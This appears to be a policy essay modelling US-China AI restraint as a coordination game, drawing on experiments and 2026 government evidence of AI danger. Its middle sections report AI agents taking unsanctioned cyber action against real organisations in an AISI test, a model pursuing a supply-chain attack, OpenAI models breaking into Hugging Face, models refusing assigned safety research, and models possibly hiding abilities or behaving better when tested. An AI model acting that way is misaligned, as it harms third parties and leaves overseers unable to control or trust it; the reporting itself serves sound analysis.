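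*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared people with language models in a simplified AI race. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han.

Two players each choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development is 50 per cent faster and always pays more in that round. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the player who is ahead wins a prize of 100. But the winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the maximum is 90 per cent, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faces a 45 per cent risk.

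A model of how strategies spread in a population predicts unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people's choices at these two levels. The best predictor of a person choosing unsafe development was whether their opponent had just done so.

Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time. Seven language models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Each model usually behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues warn against reading the models' choices as strategy or caution. When they tested a different model on the rules, it recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the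 race only 22 per cent of the time.

This experiment tests racing but not a global game. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so one player's recklessness does not endanger the other. Both players also know the maximum risk exactly, so neither has private evidence of a shared danger.

### From students to governments

Laboratory conditions favour the theory. In the three tests with private signals, students knew the payoffs, knew roughly how their signals could be wrong, and saw the results after every round. If their thresholds still differ from the predictions, there is little reason to trust an exact figure such as 7 for governments. The evidence better supports the predictions about which way payoffs move thresholds. Students generally cooperated less when cooperation required more players or when playing safe paid more, which makes it more plausible that reducing the loss from being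 left behind would encourage restraint. Szkup and Trevino likewise present their findings as evidence about the direction of effects and not about how often real groups would cooperate.

Governments may also have to make their most important choice about AI only once, so the closest comparison is with the early rounds of an experiment. In Barcelona, private signals made little difference in those rounds. Unlike students, governments have time and expert staff, but expertise would lead them to the predicted cutoff only if each expected the other to reason the same way.

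The number of players probably matters too. Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier coordination experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practising on easier versions. This gives some hope for restraint between two governments, but less for a pause that needs many participants.

The stakes are harder to compare. Szkup and Trevino gave players 24 points at the start of each round, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player an extra €20, so that nobody would lose their own money. A government might think that being left behind threatens its survival. In Barcelona, larger incentives pushed players towards the safe but worse outcome, which in the restraint game is joint racing. Governments might therefore follow the theory more closely than students do, but an experiment that raises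 a cost from 20 to 50 points is weak evidence of how governments behave when national survival is at stake.

The restraint game also differs from most of these games in how players affect each other. A student who plays safe in the currency game lowers the chance that others succeed but gains nothing from their failure, whereas a government that races alone gains an advantage and puts its rival in danger. This difference doesn't change the theory's prediction if the incentives are otherwise the same, but real people may respond to it with guilt, anger or suspicion. Experimenters also used neutral labels such as A and B, but American and Chinese officials would bring decades of rivalry to the choice. A closer test would give such officials private signals of a danger that each racer increases, and let them choose only once.

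## What evidence of danger do governments hold, and does it fit the model?

Governments learn about AI from companies, test centres, spies and the news, and nobody tells them how wrong these sources can be. Players in a laboratory experiment get their signals from the experimenter, who does tell them how wrong the signals can be. Public documents show fairly well who can get which evidence, but they reveal much less about what leaders believe.

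### What Washington sees first

American companies hold the best evidence about the most capable models, so the US government's knowledge depends largely on what they share. Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

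The administration has not published the framework. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which partners get early access. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. A rival would therefore struggle to learn which tests the NSA runs, let alone the results.

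The US government has other ways to learn about danger too. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks, where officials may see behaviour that outsiders never see.

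The clearest example of private evidence concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

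### What London and Beijing can learn

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage and published their methods and results, so Chinese officials can read them too.

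British officials also know something about the cryptographic weaknesses. They confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said it posed "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). But allies can still lose access to AI models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban in June on foreigners using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.

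Less is known about the evidence China's government holds. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments of publicly available services that could influence public opinion, and let regulators ask companies about their training data and algorithms. The Chinese government can therefore learn things about Chinese models that the US government cannot. It is not publicly known whether Chinese agencies also run secret tests for hacking ability or loss of control.

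The best public evidence of official Chinese concern is a September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to China's political, institutional and ideological security. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. A month earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China privately feared Mythos, which it could not access.

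Neither article shows how dangerous Xi Jinping thinks AI is, because Chen's documents what the ministry chose to publish and Stan's is a journalist's account of private worries.

### How evidence becomes public

Some evidence stays private for only days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test. AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By 6 August, Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) had reported the incident. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* says the institute counted 19 instances involving one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, and knew of no real-world harm.

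In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). Rival governments could therefore read the institute's explanation within three months of the test.

Also in July, OpenAI's models inadvertently broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. The break-in and similar breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI.

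Officials announced that the cryptographic weaknesses existed without saying what they were. On 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

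### How Washington and Beijing reacted

Neither government has responded to this evidence mainly by slowing AI down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the administration's terms for AI companies at a White House meeting in September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Caputo and colleagues report that after the companies' December statement, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, asked them to act responsibly and promised to ensure American leadership in AI.

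Beijing says the danger is shared but rejects claims that China is its source. In November a British agency said China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. In Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded by accusing Britain of trying to suppress China's AI development. Mao said that cyber risks from AI were a challenge for all countries and needed new rules under the United Nations.

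These public statements are weak evidence of either side's private signal, because a government that privately feared AI could still have reasons to make them.

### Are both governments measuring the same danger?

In the restraint game, both governments estimate the same shared harm, but much of the known evidence is about something other than that harm. The classified American tests measure hacking ability, which could help the United States as well as harm it. When Chen Yixin warns about Claude Mythos, he is largely worried about what a rival could do to China. In the game, that worry raises the left-behind loss, l, more than the shared danger, θ.

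If a new American AI model raises China's l from 10 to 14 and changes nothing else, the cutoff that both governments share rises from 7 to 7.75. If it also raises America's lone-racer gain, g, from 4 to 6, the cutoff rises to about 8.3. Alarming evidence of this kind makes restraint less likely unless it raises the estimated danger by more than it raises the cutoff.

The cryptographic weaknesses are evidence of both shared danger and the advantage from leading. The same mathematics protects people in many countries, so a flaw in it exposes them all, but a government that learns of the flaw first could exploit it.

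Evidence that agents act against their instructions fits the model better. The British incident and the Hugging Face break-in suggest that developers can lose control of their systems, and a Chinese developer could have the same problem.

The two governments may also weigh the same harm differently. If Beijing's estimate depends mostly on threats to the Communist Party's rule and Washington's on threats to American infrastructure, neither government can infer much about the other's estimate from its own. The global game then fits poorly, and Baliga and Sjöström's models of players with separate, private motives fit better. In those models, fear can spread until everyone races.

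Governments can also repair the weaknesses AI has exposed, an option the restraint game leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If a discovery raises the danger from 6 to 8 and repairs bring it back to 6, two governments with accurate estimates will keep racing. But if the repairs also cut l from 10 to 7, the cutoff falls to 5.5 and both will restrain.

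### What if only one side has private evidence?

A global game needs private signals on both sides. But Washington may have good private evidence, because it has early access to the strongest models, while Beijing may rely mostly on the news.

Take the extreme case, in which Washington knows the danger exactly and Beijing has only a public estimate, with a typical error of 2. Beijing's choice then depends on nothing that Washington can't see, so Washington can predict it in equilibrium. If the public estimate is 7, two outcomes are possible:

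- Beijing restrains, and Washington restrains whenever the danger is above 4.
- Beijing races, and Washington restrains only when the danger is above 10.

Each government's choice is a best reply to the other's. With a public estimate of 7, Beijing prefers restraint if Washington will probably restrain too, and racing if Washington will probably race. Both outcomes are possible at any public estimate between about 5.4 and 8.6, however good Washington's tests are. When both governments had private estimates with an error of 1 and the same public estimate, only one outcome was possible.

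The real case is less extreme, because Beijing can study Chinese models and publicly available American ones. But a private advantage for one side is not enough to produce the single threshold.

Public reports weaken the model in a second way. If a decision to restrain takes a year and test results leak or are published within weeks, both governments will have much of the same evidence by the time they choose, and accurate public evidence can again allow several outcomes. A vague announcement is less likely to do this. Everyone learned from the December warning that experts had found something serious, but not how serious, so the warning probably changed expectations without making the danger common knowledge.

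### How large are the errors, and do both sides share them?

No one knows how large the errors would be on the scale of the restraint game. Hacking tests can show what a model is able to do, but it is harder to measure what it is inclined to do. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the four models often refused to help with the safety research they were given, and a refusal gives little information about whether a model would have sabotaged the work. The institute's July test had open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so its results may not apply to ordinary use. An encouraging result could also be wrong if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

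If neither government has a prior leaning or public evidence, large errors leave the cutoff at 7 but make the governments' actions much less predictable. With an error of 3 and a true danger of 8, each government restrains 63 per cent of the time. Both restrain in 40 per cent of cases, and one restrains while the other races in 47 per cent.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Britain and the United States test many of the same companies' models, and researchers everywhere read the same papers. Chinese models may be linked to American ones too. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports Mao Ning's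 reply that China's advances came from self-reliance. If the accusation is right, some Chinese models could behave like American ones and mislead testers in the same way.

A shared error doesn't bring back several outcomes if each government also has a small error of its own, because at the cutoff each still thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or lower number. The threshold stays at 7, but the governments now tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the danger is 8, the shared error is typically 1 and each government's own error is typically 0.1. Both race in about 15 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when each has an independent error of 1. The chance that only one races falls from 27 to 3 per cent.

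If both governments' testers overlook the same trick that an AI model uses to hide its abilities, the governments share an error without knowing it. This differs from sharing evidence, such as a published report that both have read. Such a report is a public signal, which can move the cutoff or allow several outcomes.

### Does the warning reach anyone who can act?

The model treats a government as one person who sees a signal and chooses. In Washington, agencies and companies see the signal first. It seems to have fairly few steps to reach the president since October, when Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Chen Yixin's article shows that one of China's most senior security officials is paying attention.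 Public documents don't show which test results either country's president has seen, or whether he found them convincing.

Companies may also filter the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been preparing to sell shares to the public, must persuade investors that their businesses are sound and governments that their models are safe enough. But commercial pressure does not always suppress bad news, since OpenAI still announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

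Suppose there is a chance, ρ (rho), that a warning never reaches a government's leaders, in which case the government keeps racing. A government whose leaders did get the warning has to allow for this happening to its rival. The cutoff is then

7 + 3ρ.

The cutoff is 7.6 if one warning in five gets lost and 8.5 if half do. A government could therefore make restraint more likely by showing its rival that its leaders receive and read their own experts' warnings, even without revealing what the warnings say.

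### What does each know about the other's evidence?

In a standard global game, both players know how accurate each other's signals are. That isn't true here, because even American companies don't know all of the NSA's thresholds, and China's tests are at least as obscure.

This mismatch may matter less than it seems. Suppose Washington's error is 0.1 and Beijing's is 1, and neither has a prior view of the danger. A government whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff still thinks the other is equally likely to be more or less alarmed, so both cutoffs stay at 7. The same holds if each is unsure how accurate the other's tests are, provided it thinks the results are as likely to be too high as too low. The better-informed government does lose more from mistakes, however. At a danger of 8, Washington almost always restrains, but Beijing mistakenly races 16 per cent of the time. As a result, Washington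 loses 2.9 on average and Beijing loses 0.6.

Disagreement about who is more alarmed matters more. Washington might reason that Beijing hasn't seen the latest American models and so probably underestimates the danger. If Washington thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of this and Beijing agrees, the cutoff stays at 7, because Beijing allows for Washington's greater alarm. But if Beijing thinks it is just as alarmed as Washington, each knows the other's view, and both have accurate estimates, the cutoff rises to about 7.8.

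No public document records how alarmed either government thinks the other is. Some warnings do reach both governments at once. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said publicly that advanced AI hacking tools would become widely available within months. CyberScoop noted that the agencies did not specifically cite any secret sources. Beijing could read the warning but had to guess what evidence the agencies were withholding.
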